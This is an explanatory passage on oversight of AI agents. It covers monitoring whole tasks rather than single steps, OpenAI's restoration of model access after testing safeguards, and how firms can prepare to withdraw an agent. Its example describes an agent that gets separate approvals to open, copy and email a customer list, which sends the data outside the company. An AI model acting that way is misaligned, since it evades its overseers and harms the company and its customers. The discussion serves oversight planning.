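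Monitoring the whole task matters because a person can approve every step and still not want the result. For example, a manager might separately approve an agent's requests to open a customer list, copy it into a spreadsheet and email a spreadsheet to a supplier, without realising that the agent would be sending the list outside the company.

This is OpenAI's own account, and the replay used situations much like those that had shaped the safeguards, so the safeguards may work less well against new kinds of failure. In July 2026 the company reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored access. Bodkin and colleagues referred in October to recent incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic with models that neither company had released to the public. OpenAI might therefore have to revise its decision on access again.

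An ordinary firm can prepare for the same situation before it installs an agent. It can write down which incidents would lead it to withdraw the agent, who may order the withdrawal, and what evidence would justify bringing the agent back. It also needs people who can do the work in the meantime. An insurer with only enough staff to review 299 of its 100,000 monthly letters can't switch off the model that writes them.
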